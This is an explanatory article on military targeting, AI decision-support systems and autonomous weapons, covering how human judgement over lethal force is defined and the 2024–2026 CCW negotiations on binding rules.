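# Keeping human judgement in control of lethal force and military escalation: laws, institutions and the pace of technology

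## How militaries decide to use lethal force, and where software enters

Military targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack, pick a weapon and carry out the attack. Most of it happens at desks, where analysts, planners, lawyers and commanders handle a proposed target in turn, often over days, before anyone fires. The procedure is meant to ensure that each use of force serves a purpose and stays within the law. Software now does part of the work at nearly every stage, and some weapons can find and strike a target without further human action. Arguments about keeping people in charge of lethal force are largely about which parts of this process a person must still do, and how well.

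The United States and Israel began a war against Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces reportedly struck more than 1,000 targets in the first day and more than 13,000 within 38 days, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, an analysis by a serving US lieutenant colonel. That is an average of about 340 a day. US forces did much of the work using the Maven Smart System, a program from the data company Palantir that combines intelligence from many sources and proposes targets.

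### One strike, step by step

The US military's targeting manual, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), divides the targeting cycle into six phases. Other armed forces divide the cycle slightly differently, and in practice staffs run phases at the same time or go back to earlier ones. Suppose the target is a fuel depot that supplies an enemy armoured brigade from the edge of a town.

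The cycle starts when the joint force commander (the officer in charge of all the services in an operation) states what the campaign should achieve, based on guidance from the president and the defense secretary. In this case, the aim is to stop the brigade before it reaches a river. The commander also sets priorities and specifies who may approve which attacks. People set the aim, though software can forecast enemy movements and search databases for sites relevant to it.

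Analysts then work out how the brigade gets its fuel and which links matter most, and they open an electronic folder on the depot. Intelligence agencies may vet the target, but under the manual they do this only when the risk of misidentification is high or the target may have a civilian use, because vetting everything would overwhelm them. A board then validates the depot by checking it against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders on when US forces may fire). If the depot passes, it goes on a list of approved targets, perhaps with restrictions. The hospital down the road goes on a separate no-strike list.

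The most visible use of software in this phase was in the Iran war. Maven drew on hundreds of intelligence sources to identify and rank targets, and Anthropic's AI model, Claude, supplied what The Washington Institute describes as an additional reasoning layer. An analyst may therefore first learn of the depot because a program ranked it near the top of a list.

In the third phase, specialists match a weapon to the target and estimate the harm to civilians nearby. Computers have done much of this arithmetic for years, but under the manual, nobody may decide on a strike that could kill civilians "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a threshold set for the region, the decision goes up to the defense secretary or the president.

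The commander then approves, rejects or amends the prioritised list of targets, and staff assign aircraft and issue orders. Because the commander is approving a list, the depot may get little individual attention.

The aircrew then plan the flight, confirm that the depot still matches its description in the folder, and strike. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is no longer lawful. Software may steer the bomb and, in an autonomous weapon, also choose the target. Software now also helps analysts assess the damage afterwards and recommend whether to strike again.

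Unlike a depot, a missile launcher on a truck may be gone in ten minutes. For such targets, the manual provides a faster process called dynamic targeting: find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. The same legal checks apply, but staff may know less about the target when they approve the strike. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can go from detection to attack after a much shorter approval process. The manual's remedy is to decide as much as possible in advance, so that the officer on the spot already knows what the commander would accept.

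Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, has said that AI helped cut processes from hours or days to seconds. His remark, as The Washington Institute reports it, does not separate the work AI did from the human decision, so a search could take seconds and the approval could still take an hour. The Joint Chiefs of Staff encourage commanders to automate steps where they can, but warn staff against "the temptation to rely on automation for targeting expertise".

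### Autonomous weapons, decision-support systems and remotely piloted drones

News coverage often treats these as the same thing. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. It does not have to contain any AI. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that the Israeli Harpy, a drone that has been able to detect and destroy enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the definition. Governments worry more about weapons that recognise vehicles or people in a cluttered landscape. Ukrainian intelligence says that Russia fielded one, the V2U, in February 2025. It can reportedly pick out and attack targets with no radio link to an operator.

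A decision-support system, such as Maven, is software that analyses data and recommends targets or courses of action to a person who formally decides. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) place autonomous weapons and decision-support systems at different points in the targeting cycle. An autonomous weapon acts only in the attack phase, while decision support can shape every phase before and after it. If an autonomous weapon mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, it may fire at once. If a decision-support system makes the same mistake, people die only if somebody acts on it. That person has a chance to catch the error, but only if they check the recommendation.

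A remotely piloted drone is an aircraft whose pilot is not on board. The term does not specify whether a person or software picks the target. An operator who watches a drone's video feed, chooses a truck and fires a missile at it is not using an autonomous weapon.

The same weapon can fall into different categories depending on how it is used. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian airfields in June 2025, operators chose the targets on their screens, but the drones could correct their course and finish the attack after losing the signal. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drone as able to carry out a whole mission under supervision, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target. Just Security concludes that a military's choice about how to use a weapon can matter as much as what the weapon can do. This makes it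 harder to write rules, because an inspector cannot tell from a drone's hardware how its owner will use it.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe the human role in terms of a decision "loop". With a person in the loop, somebody must approve each attack; on the loop, somebody can watch and stop attacks; out of the loop, nobody can do either once the weapon is active. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, uses its own terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) matches the two sets of terms as follows.

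| Loop term | Pentagon category | What the person does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Semi-autonomous | Selects the target, or a specific group of targets | A homing missile fired at a chosen aircraft |
| On the loop | Operator-supervised autonomous | Watches, and can stop an attack that needs no approval | A ship's defences against a salvo of missiles |
| Out of the loop | Autonomous | Activates the weapon | A drone that hunts for radars by itself |

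The Pentagon's categories are only a rough match. It treats operator-supervised weapons as a kind of autonomous weapon, since they can fire without the operator doing anything. Its semi-autonomous category is also looser than "a person approves each attack" suggests, because an operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, and leave the rest to the weapon. In a hard case from Just Security, a commander sends a swarm of drones against a tank formation that scouts saw twenty minutes earlier, but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking what the commander chose.

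A larger gap is that the loop terms describe only the end of the cycle. A pilot who presses the button is in the loop even if software found the target, ranked it and estimated the civilian deaths. The directive has the same limit, since it covers weapon systems but not planning programs that are separate from them. Yet militaries now use much of their AI for planning. *Deciding under algorithms* (2026), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), finds that militaries use decision support mostly before the use of force, when staff plan attacks and choose targets.

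### What the law asks of the person who decides

The law of war, also called international humanitarian law, applies whatever tools an army uses. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) says that the duty to comply falls on the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks, and that a machine cannot fulfil it for them. The duties that matter most here are distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack.

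Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objectives, never civilians or civilian objects as such. Recognising an object does not settle its status, which can change. A school is a civilian object until soldiers occupy it, and it may become one again if they leave. Under the US manual, such a building counts as a military objective only if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite advantage in the circumstances at the time. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in the fighting, and a camera may not be able to establish whether they are doing so.

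Precautions are the practical steps an attacker must take to spare civilians. Planners check that the target is what they think it is and weigh how the weapon, the weather and the surroundings could endanger people nearby. They warn the population before a bombardment unless the attack depends on surprise, and they cancel the attack if the facts change.

Proportionality forbids an attack when the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attacker anticipates. Suppose a program predicts that striking the fuel depot at night would kill six civilians. Even if that prediction is exact, whether the strike is proportionate depends on the military advantage. If the brigade is about to overrun a town and has no other fuel, a commander might reasonably accept those deaths. If the brigade is already withdrawing, or has two more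 depots up the road, the same six deaths may well be excessive. No unit of measurement converts lives into hours of delay, so somebody has to decide what the delay is worth and answer for the decision. Better estimates help with this, and the ICRC accepts that well-designed decision support may reduce civilian harm.

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is directly responsible for it. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders must also act to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, set out this duty. Commanders can be liable if they knew of a violation, or had information from which they should have known, and failed to take feasible steps to prevent or punish it. The rule assumes that a commander can know what is going on. That may not hold in a hypothetical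 case from an article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, where an officer has ninety seconds to approve a target proposed by an ally's model that the officer has never been able to inspect.

### Killing in a war and widening one

The decision to strike the depot is tactical. Officers make it during a war that political leaders have chosen to fight, under rules those leaders have approved. A decision to escalate is strategic. It may be a decision to start a war, extend it to another country, or use a kind of weapon that neither side has yet used. Heads of government usually make such decisions, with few precedents to guide them, and the main danger is misjudging how an adversary will respond. The law-of-war duties above help little with these decisions, since a state can fully meet the duty of distinction in a war it was unwise to start.

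Some strikes are both tactical and strategic decisions, which is one reason sensitive targets go up to the political leadership under the US manual. The first day's targets in Iran included the country's supreme leader, Ayatollah Ali Khamenei. Nearly nine months later, O'Connor (2026) reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran, now under Khamenei's son, was still attacking US forces in the region and that the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that militaries use targeting systems to produce as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. The war shows that a force can make tactical decisions much faster without making strategic ones any easier, though one unfinished war cannot show that the software caused the misjudgement.

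### Where the parties divide

The debate is over what human responsibility for killing requires, and hardly anyone argues that people should give it up. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium until, among other things, the speed and scale of military systems do not exceed what their users can mentally handle and life-and-death decisions are not automated in practice. The US government does not support a ban on autonomous weapons, and argued in a 2018 paper cited by the Congressional Research Service that automated functions can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians. Treaty supporters want "meaningful human control", while the US directive calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment".

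Much of the disagreement is about facts. A rule that requires people to approve a machine's recommendations protects civilians if they usually examine them first, but mainly provides someone to blame if they usually approve them without checking. Some kinds of combat may leave no time to check. At the strategic level, the parties disagree about whether AI advice would push leaders towards escalation. They also disagree about whether rival states would keep to limits that are hard to verify, and whether technology changes faster than the rules meant to govern it, which is known as the pacing problem.

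That last dispute depends heavily on governance capacity: the authority, staff, expertise, information and time that an institution has to make and enforce rules. Directive 3000.09 shows why having this capacity differs from having a written rule. Unless an exception applies, three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before fielding, after testing and a legal review. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this procedure for urgent military need. When machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again. Each step needs qualified people with access to the system and time to examine it.

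## What a human must do for a decision to count as human judgement

Rival standards for human involvement lead to different conclusions about two cases. In the first, an operator approves every attack by pressing a button whenever a screen lights up. In the second, a commander spends days studying an area and then releases a weapon that picks its own targets there.

### The competing standards

Article 36, a British campaign group named after the treaty provision that obliges states to check the legality of new weapons, introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 in a critique of British policy. The government had promised to keep weapons under human control, and the group objected that this meant little until somebody specified how much control, and over what. The group called for control over each attack and soon added three conditions. The people who plan and launch an attack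 must know enough about the area, the weapon's effects and why a particular object has been identified as a target. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assessed the information must be accountable for the outcome.

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre worried about holding new weapons to a stricter standard than old ones. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, a 2015 primer for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, they noted that users of unguided bombs had little control over what they hit. Their version of meaningful human control requires operators to make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and to know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that the action is lawful. Sound design, testing and training must also give operators effective control. The standard does not require a person to choose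 every target. Scharre had earlier led the group that drafted Directive 3000.09, and the primer is closer to the Pentagon's position than to Article 36's.

The Congressional Research Service explains that the directive's standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", means human involvement in decisions about "how, when, where, and why the weapon will be ...", not manual control of the weapon. The appropriate level varies with the weapon and the setting. The best argument for this flexibility is that a single fixed rule would either outlaw the missile defences that ships' crews depend on or be too loose to restrain anyone on land. The drawback is that the directive sets no minimum, so it is hard to say what would breach it.

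States have sought shared wording at the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the main forum for talks on autonomous weapons, which decides by consensus. Its expert group agreed in 2019 that "human judgement" was essential, as India (2025) reminded other delegations. Later drafts went further, and Article 36's *A36 comments on 26 July rolling text* (2024) discusses the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement and judgement", which had become "context-appropriate human judgement and control" in the group's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025). The term "context-appropriate" did not specify when the person has to act. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the chair asked states whether using the term meant they accepted that people could exercise control before the weapon selects a target.

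The group's final text, adopted on 4 September 2026, calls for "control and human judgement", where the June draft had "human judgement and control". The change in word order was one of the sharpest disputes of the last session, according to the South Korean weekly Hankyoreh 21's *‘인간 통제’ 문턱 낮아진 AI 무기, 재앙 되나* (2026). "Human" describes both nouns in the June draft but only judgement in the final text, and Portugal and Pakistan objected that a machine could then exercise the control.

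Pakistan explained in 2025 why it wanted both judgement and control. It defined judgement as answering the legal questions of distinction, proportionality and precautions, and control as the ability to act on the answers by starting an attack, stopping it or changing its method or target. For example, an officer who realises that the target is a school but cannot recall the drone has judgement without control. If an operator can abort at any moment but sees only a red dot, they have control but no basis for judging whether the attack is lawful.

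The final text also lost much of the detail on what an operator must do. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement from the start of that session, praised draft limits on target types, area, duration and number of engagements, and a rule that only a human could change the weapon's target and mission parameters. Hankyoreh 21 reports that the cap on engagements and the rule on mission parameters were removed. If so, the rule must have been removed very late, because a United Nations transcript shows Türkiye interpreting a clause on mission parameters only hours before adoption. The text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, according to the chair's summary in another UN transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

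Türkiye also put on record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia told the later meeting that states should each decide the forms of control. In November the treaty's Review Conference ended without a mandate to negotiate binding rules, which Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes to US and Russian opposition. That month, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) kept the older term, urging states to preserve "meaningful human control". But Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026) argues that how a text characterises control matters more than which term it uses.

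### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people control an action when it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is their own. The paper extends this idea from a single mind to a whole system of people, software and hardware, and proposes two conditions for control.

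One condition for human control, called tracking, is that the system must respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, so that if the reasons changed, its behaviour would change too. If an ambulance pulls up beside a missile launcher just before a strike and the attack goes ahead unchanged, the system is not tracking a reason that plainly matters. A landmine fails this condition because it explodes whether a soldier or a child steps on it. The response can come from a person rather than the software, because an operator who sees the ambulance and diverts the missile is part of the system.

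The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and to grasp that others may rightly hold them to account for its effects. That person may be a commander or an engineer far from the operator. Somebody who sits beside an abort button without knowing what the software looks for does not meet the condition. Being near the trigger is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for control, which makes tracing an advance on describing control as having a human "in the loop".

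One difficulty is deciding whose reasons a weapon should track. A commander may want a radar destroyed by dawn regardless of what stands next to it, and a weapon that tracked this wish perfectly would be tracking the wrong reasons. The law of war at least sets a minimum for which reasons must count in targeting. Tracking is also hard to verify, because nobody can rerun an attack with every relevant fact changed. An investigator needs questions they can answer from logs, training records and witness accounts.

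### A working test

The standards and the philosophical account overlap enough to yield five such questions about the person whose judgement is supposed to count.

- Information: did they know what the target was, why it had come up, how often such proposals are wrong, and who or what was nearby?
- Time: did they have long enough to examine this, and to ask for more if they had doubts?
- Competence: did they have the training to recognise the kinds of mistake the system makes?
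- Power to refuse: could they reject or stop the attack, without punishment and without somebody else quietly reversing the decision?
- Responsibility: was it clear beforehand that they would answer for the decision, and did they have enough of the other four for that to be fair?

Strength in one part of the test does not make up for weakness in another. Even a highly trained officer is guessing if there are only four seconds to decide. The person does not have to pass the test at the moment of firing. A commander may pass it when activating a weapon, but then it matters how long the commander's information stays accurate.

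### A gun, a radar hunter and a list

Many warships carry a radar-guided gun as a last defence against missiles. On automatic, it fires at fast incoming objects without waiting for approval. A missile travelling at 300 metres a second covers the last two kilometres in under seven seconds, so nobody could usefully consider each shot. The officer exercises judgement earlier, by concluding that an attack is likely and that no friendly or civilian aircraft is close, and by deciding when to switch the gun back to manual. At sea, with a clear radar picture, those conclusions can hold for several minutes, and the officer can stop the gun if the picture changes. A trained officer can therefore pass all five parts when switching the gun to automatic.

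Mistakes remain possible. During a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, the gun on the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American aircraft that was towing its practice target. Both crew members ejected safely. Investigators traced the machine's error to the gunnery officer's decision to order fire while the aircraft was still within the gun's range, which the officer should have known not to do.

A loitering munition is a drone that circles until it finds a target and then dives into it. Suppose a commander tells one to attack any air-defence radar within a square 40 km on each side for six hours. The commander has chosen the type of target, the area and the time limit, but does not know which radars will switch on, or where. Article 36 sees this lack of knowledge as the source of the legal and ethical problems of autonomous weapons.

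Choosing radars as the targets solves most of the problem of distinction. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) recommends restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks and military radars. The status of these objects is much less likely to have changed by the time of the strike than that of a bus that was carrying troops. Proportionality is harder, because a radar truck may park beside a block of flats in the fifth hour. The commander's information will probably stay accurate if the square is empty desert, but it will not if the square includes a city, and jamming may make it impossible to recall the drone. A 5 km square would have one sixty-fourth of the area, which is small enough for someone to study.

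In the third case, software scores people by how closely their calls, movements and contacts resemble those of known fighters, and sends an officer 100 names. If the officer has an hour, that leaves 36 seconds per name. A radar can be identified by its signal, but a person becomes a lawful target through their role or conduct, and resemblance is weak evidence of either. A fighter's cousin who phones him every day might score as highly as a fellow fighter. To pass the test, the officer would need the evidence behind each score, the system's error rate, time to consult other sources and freedom to reject half the list. An officer given only a name, a score and a quota meets almost none of the test's requirements except formal responsibility.

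None of the competing texts rules on these exact cases, so the table applies their wording to them.

| Case | Meaningful human control (Article 36) | Appropriate levels of human judgment (US) | CCW text, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ship's gun | Probably met, if brief and closely supervised | Met; the directive exempts such defences from senior approval | Probably covered, and met by control at activation |
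| Radar hunter | Not met, unless the user knows the area well enough to foresee each attack | Can be met, after testing and senior approval | Covered; requires control and judgement but sets no cap on attacks |
| List of people | Not met if approval is a formality | Directive does not reach separate planning software | Outside the definition if a person must approve each strike |

The CCW entries depend on how the text defines an autonomous weapon. EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers a combination of weapons and components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without an operator's intervention. Because the test is capability, a ship's gun that could also hit a crewed aircraft probably meets the definition. In the United Nations transcript, the chair explained that a weapon does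 not meet it if the people planning or carrying out the attack have picked a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The radar hunter does meet it, because "any air-defence radar" is a category rather than a specific group.

The standards disagree about the radar hunter because they differ on when judgement has to happen. The American standard allows a commander to judge a whole mission in advance, while Article 36 wants a person to know about each attack. They disagree about the list because two of them barely apply to software that only makes suggestions, even though the list has the weakest human check of the three cases. Even the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not cover the list while an officer approves each name. A 2024 CCW draft came closer to covering it by extending its description to weapons that need "only nominal human input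 after activation". Article 36 supported that clause as a guard against loopholes.

### The responsibility gap

The most influential argument that autonomy leaves nobody to blame is in the philosopher Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007).

1. An armed force may fight justly only if someone can fairly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. A truly autonomous weapon chooses targets in ways that its makers and users cannot fully predict or control.
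3. Its programmers are not responsible for choices they could not foresee, especially if they warned the buyer of the risk.
4. The commander is not responsible either, because the order to deploy the weapon did not determine whom it would kill.
5. The machine cannot be responsible, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. So no one is responsible, and using such a weapon is wrong.

Sparrow had in mind a machine much more independent than the radar-hunting weapon, whose user knows exactly what kind of signal it searches for. His argument is stronger against weapons that learn from data, because their makers often cannot say in advance what will cause them to make errors.

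Premise 4 is the easiest to attack. A commander who releases an unpredictable weapon near civilians has chosen to risk their lives, and people ordinarily blame those who take such risks. Legal guilt is harder to establish. Command responsibility concerns crimes by subordinates, and a machine commits no crimes, so a prosecutor would normally have to charge the commander directly. Most war crimes require intent or knowledge, or at least something close to recklessness. A commander who tested the weapon, chose the area carefully and was unlucky would probably not be guilty of a crime.

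That is also true of a careful soldier who makes an honest mistake, and this weakens premise 1. War already produces many deaths for which no individual deserves punishment. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, in *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), argue that it matters more whether the weapon distributes risk fairly, and they want public regulation of how manufacturers design and build it. On this view, there may be no one to blame for deaths within a justified level of risk, but regulators and commanders still answer for the level they accepted. This will not satisfy readers who think that victims are owed a person to blame.

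State responsibility closes a different part of the gap. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a state that is party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and may owe compensation for violations, even if no guilty individual has been identified. This is a good reply to the claim that the law has no one to hold responsible, although victims often lack a court in which to sue a foreign state. It does not answer Sparrow's question about which person could fairly bear the blame. *Statement on Box V* (2026), by the treaty campaign Stop Killer Robots, welcomes draft language saying that accountability cannot pass to machines, and adds that meaningful accountability depends on meaningful control.

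Responsibility can also fall on the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a heavily automated system fails, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. This protects the system and the organisation behind it. One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand in conditions they had rarely practised because of automation. They made serious errors, but the aircraft's design and their training contributed to those errors.

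The officer with 100 names is in a similar position. After a wrongful killing, the log will record that the officer approved the name, but it may not record who set the hourly quota, who decided to leave out the underlying evidence, or who bought the software without asking for its error rate. Those people had more control over the outcome than the officer, and an inquiry that examines only the approval will miss them.

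## The case for a new binding treaty

The ICRC, Human Rights Watch, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots and many states, including Austria, Brazil and Ireland, want a new treaty on autonomous weapons. Automated Decision Research, the coalition's monitoring project, counts 130 states that have at some point backed one (*Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE*, 2026). Supporters think the existing law of war was written for human attackers and leaves too much open when a machine picks the target. Most also hold that a machine should never decide to kill a person, however accurate it is. They want the rules in a treaty because a government can change its own policy at any time.

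### A law written for human attackers

Both sides accept that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, but they disagree about whether it gives enough guidance. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions. When an aircraft bombs a fuel depot, it is clear who those people are and what they have to check. But if a commander releases an autonomous drone over a district for six hours and it strikes eight vehicles, the law does not settle whether that is one attack or eight attacks that each need an assessment. A state that counts it as one can comply with a single assessment before launch, when nobody knows which vehicles the drone will find.

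Most governments at the CCW's November 2026 conference held that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting decisions, JURIST reports. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) says that the user of an autonomous weapon probably does not know who or what it will hit, or when and where. The ICRC thinks specific limits would also help manufacturers, who would know what they may build before they design a weapon. The United States and Russia say existing law is sufficient, according to The Irish Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* (2026).

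The ICRC also rejects the claim that new technology makes war more humane, pointing to the devastation in today's most technologically advanced conflicts. This is weak evidence about autonomous weapons, because governments chose how to fight those wars and nobody knows how many civilians would have died if they had used older equipment.

### Whether a machine should decide who dies

Christof Heyns, then the UN's investigator of unlawful killings, made the best-known version of the moral objection in a 2013 report to the Human Rights Council. He argued that machines have neither morality nor mortality and so should not hold the power of life and death over people. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert who similarly said in August 2026 that weapons that target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

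What is usually called the dignity argument holds that a soldier killed by an autonomous weapon suffers a wrong, because the weapon fired when a sensor matched a profile and no person ever considered whether this human being should die. On this view, the soldier is wronged even if a human attacker could lawfully have killed him in the same place, so the argument does not depend on machines making mistakes.

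Critics reply that a gunner shelling a trench from 20 km away does not consider individuals either, and few people call artillery an affront to dignity. They add that if machines turned out to kill fewer bystanders, the argument would mean accepting extra deaths so that a human makes the decision. Supporters can answer that someone on the gunner's side has at least judged that the trench holds enemy soldiers at that moment. But this makes the wrong a matter of degree, depending on how much a person knew and decided beforehand. By that standard, sending a machine against one observed trench might be acceptable, while an officer's approval of a list of names with little scrutiny might not be. The argument also does not apply to weapons that attack incoming missiles.

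For that reason, the ICRC's more practical case for banning weapons that target people may be more persuasive to governments. The law protects fighters who are wounded or trying to surrender. A soldier lying face down might be hurt, giving up or taking cover, and a sensor may miss the context needed to tell which. In its August paper to the expert group, the ICRC finds it difficult to imagine a realistic battle in which such weapons would not create a significant risk of violations. It also expects these weapons to spread to police forces, which may use lethal force only as a last resort, and to armed groups and criminals. The argument about surrender would weaken if machines learned to recognise it reliably, but the dignity argument would not.

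### Why supporters want the rules in a treaty

A defense secretary can rewrite Directive 3000.09, and President Trump has already ordered an update in NSPM-11, a memorandum of 5 June 2026. Leaving a treaty takes longer. Under Article 9 of the CCW, a party that withdraws remains bound for a year after giving notice. If it is at war when the year ends, it remains bound until the fighting stops. The same rule would apply to a new protocol to the convention, so a government could not drop its obligations in the middle of a campaign.

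Treaties are much less permanent than campaigners sometimes imply. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. But a treaty makes abandoning a rule slower and more public than any directive does.

### The two-tier proposal

The ICRC set out the core of the proposed treaty in 2021. Stop Killer Robots' *ICRC calls for new legal rules to address autonomy in weapons systems* summarises it as bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on using autonomous weapons to target people, with rules to keep all others under human control. Diplomats call this a two-tier approach because it would prohibit some weapons and restrict the rest.

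A weapon counts as unpredictable if its user cannot foresee the effects of its force, either because of its design or because of how it is used. The obvious example is a weapon whose software keeps learning after launch, since it could start targeting things it never encountered in testing. The ban could also cover an otherwise predictable weapon if a commander sent it somewhere its makers had never tested it.

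The ban on targeting people depends on what the weapon is designed to detect. The ICRC's proposed wording covers any weapon triggered by a person's presence or whose target profile represents a person. It would ban a drone that searches for men with rifles, even if the drone never made an error. It would not ban a drone that searches for tanks, even though the drone kills the crew, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

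For everything else, the treaty would limit the types of target, the area, the duration, the situations and the scale of use, and would require enough supervision for a person to step in. Each limit addresses a different source of error. A short mission leaves less time for a bus to pull up beside the target, and a small area is easier for staff to study. Restricting the situations could keep a weapon out of towns. A cap on the number of strikes matters most when the software has a systematic fault. A drone that mistakes one kind of tractor for a rocket launcher could attack every such tractor in the district before anyone noticed. With a cap of two strikes, it would have to stop after the second, and someone could check what it had hit.

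This proposal is much narrower than the phrase "ban on killer robots" suggests. A ship's missile defences could remain legal, and so could a radar-hunting drone with tight enough limits on area and time.

### The draft text and what states dispute in it

Since 2024 the CCW's expert group, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, has worked on a "rolling text" of possible treaty elements. The December 2025 version, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains most of the second tier and little of the first. The table lists its main elements alongside the disputes that continued until the group adopted its final report in September 2026.

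| Element | December 2025 draft | Dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator's intervention in those tasks | Some states wanted to go by the weapon's purpose or main function; the final text goes by capability |
| Bans | Weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires | The ICRC wants a ban on weapons that target people |
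| Limits on use | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of strikes; military objects only | The restriction to military objects had gone by July, and reportedly the cap on strikes by September |
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | The final text reorders the phrase; Türkiye denies that it adds to existing law |
| Reviews, testing and training | States "should" carry them out | Stop Killer Robots wants legal duties |
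| Responsibility | Stays with states and people; states "must" be able to investigate incidents | Türkiye reads "must" as restating duties that each state already has |

The bans add less to existing law than they seem to. Using a weapon whose effects nobody can limit "as required by IHL" (international humanitarian law) is already unlawful, so a state that accepts this ban gives up no legal right. The ICRC asked for its two additions, the ban on targeting people and the restriction to objects that are military by nature, partly so that the text would do more than repeat existing law. It nonetheless told states in August that the July draft was a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. Its strategy was to start talks and strengthen the text later. The risk was that opponents would treat the weaker draft as the most they had to offer, and the September session weakened it further.

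The text had also gained some protections earlier in the year. The December draft did not require weapons to be predictable and traceable, and participants at a January consultation asked the chair to restore those requirements, according to Acheson (2026) in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*. The July draft included them, along with a requirement that people be able to explain how a weapon works.

The choice of verb matters as much as the content. The December draft tells states what they "should" do about testing, training and legal reviews "in addition to their legal obligations", which implies that these steps are not obligations. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposes deleting that phrase so that the steps could become duties. Türkiye took the opposite view on the last day of the September session. According to the United Nations transcript, its delegate said that even "must" bound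 each state only as far as its existing treaties did, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a binding instrument.

Decision-support systems fall almost entirely outside the text, since a person formally approves each strike. The December draft does ask states to reduce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, but only among people who use autonomous weapons. It also lacks the 2024 wording on "nominal human input", which might have covered approvals that are mere formalities. A treaty on these lines could even encourage armies to escape its limits on area and duration by adding an officer with four seconds to approve each strike, which might make civilians no safer.

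### From informal talks to the Seventh Review Conference

In November 2013, a few months after Heyns's report, the CCW's parties agreed to discuss autonomous weapons informally. After three years of meetings, the Fifth Review Conference created the expert group in 2016 (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). The group agreed 11 guiding principles in 2019 and then stalled. Switzerland (2021), speaking for 16 states at the Sixth Review Conference, said the outcome of the group's latest session had "disappointed us deeply".

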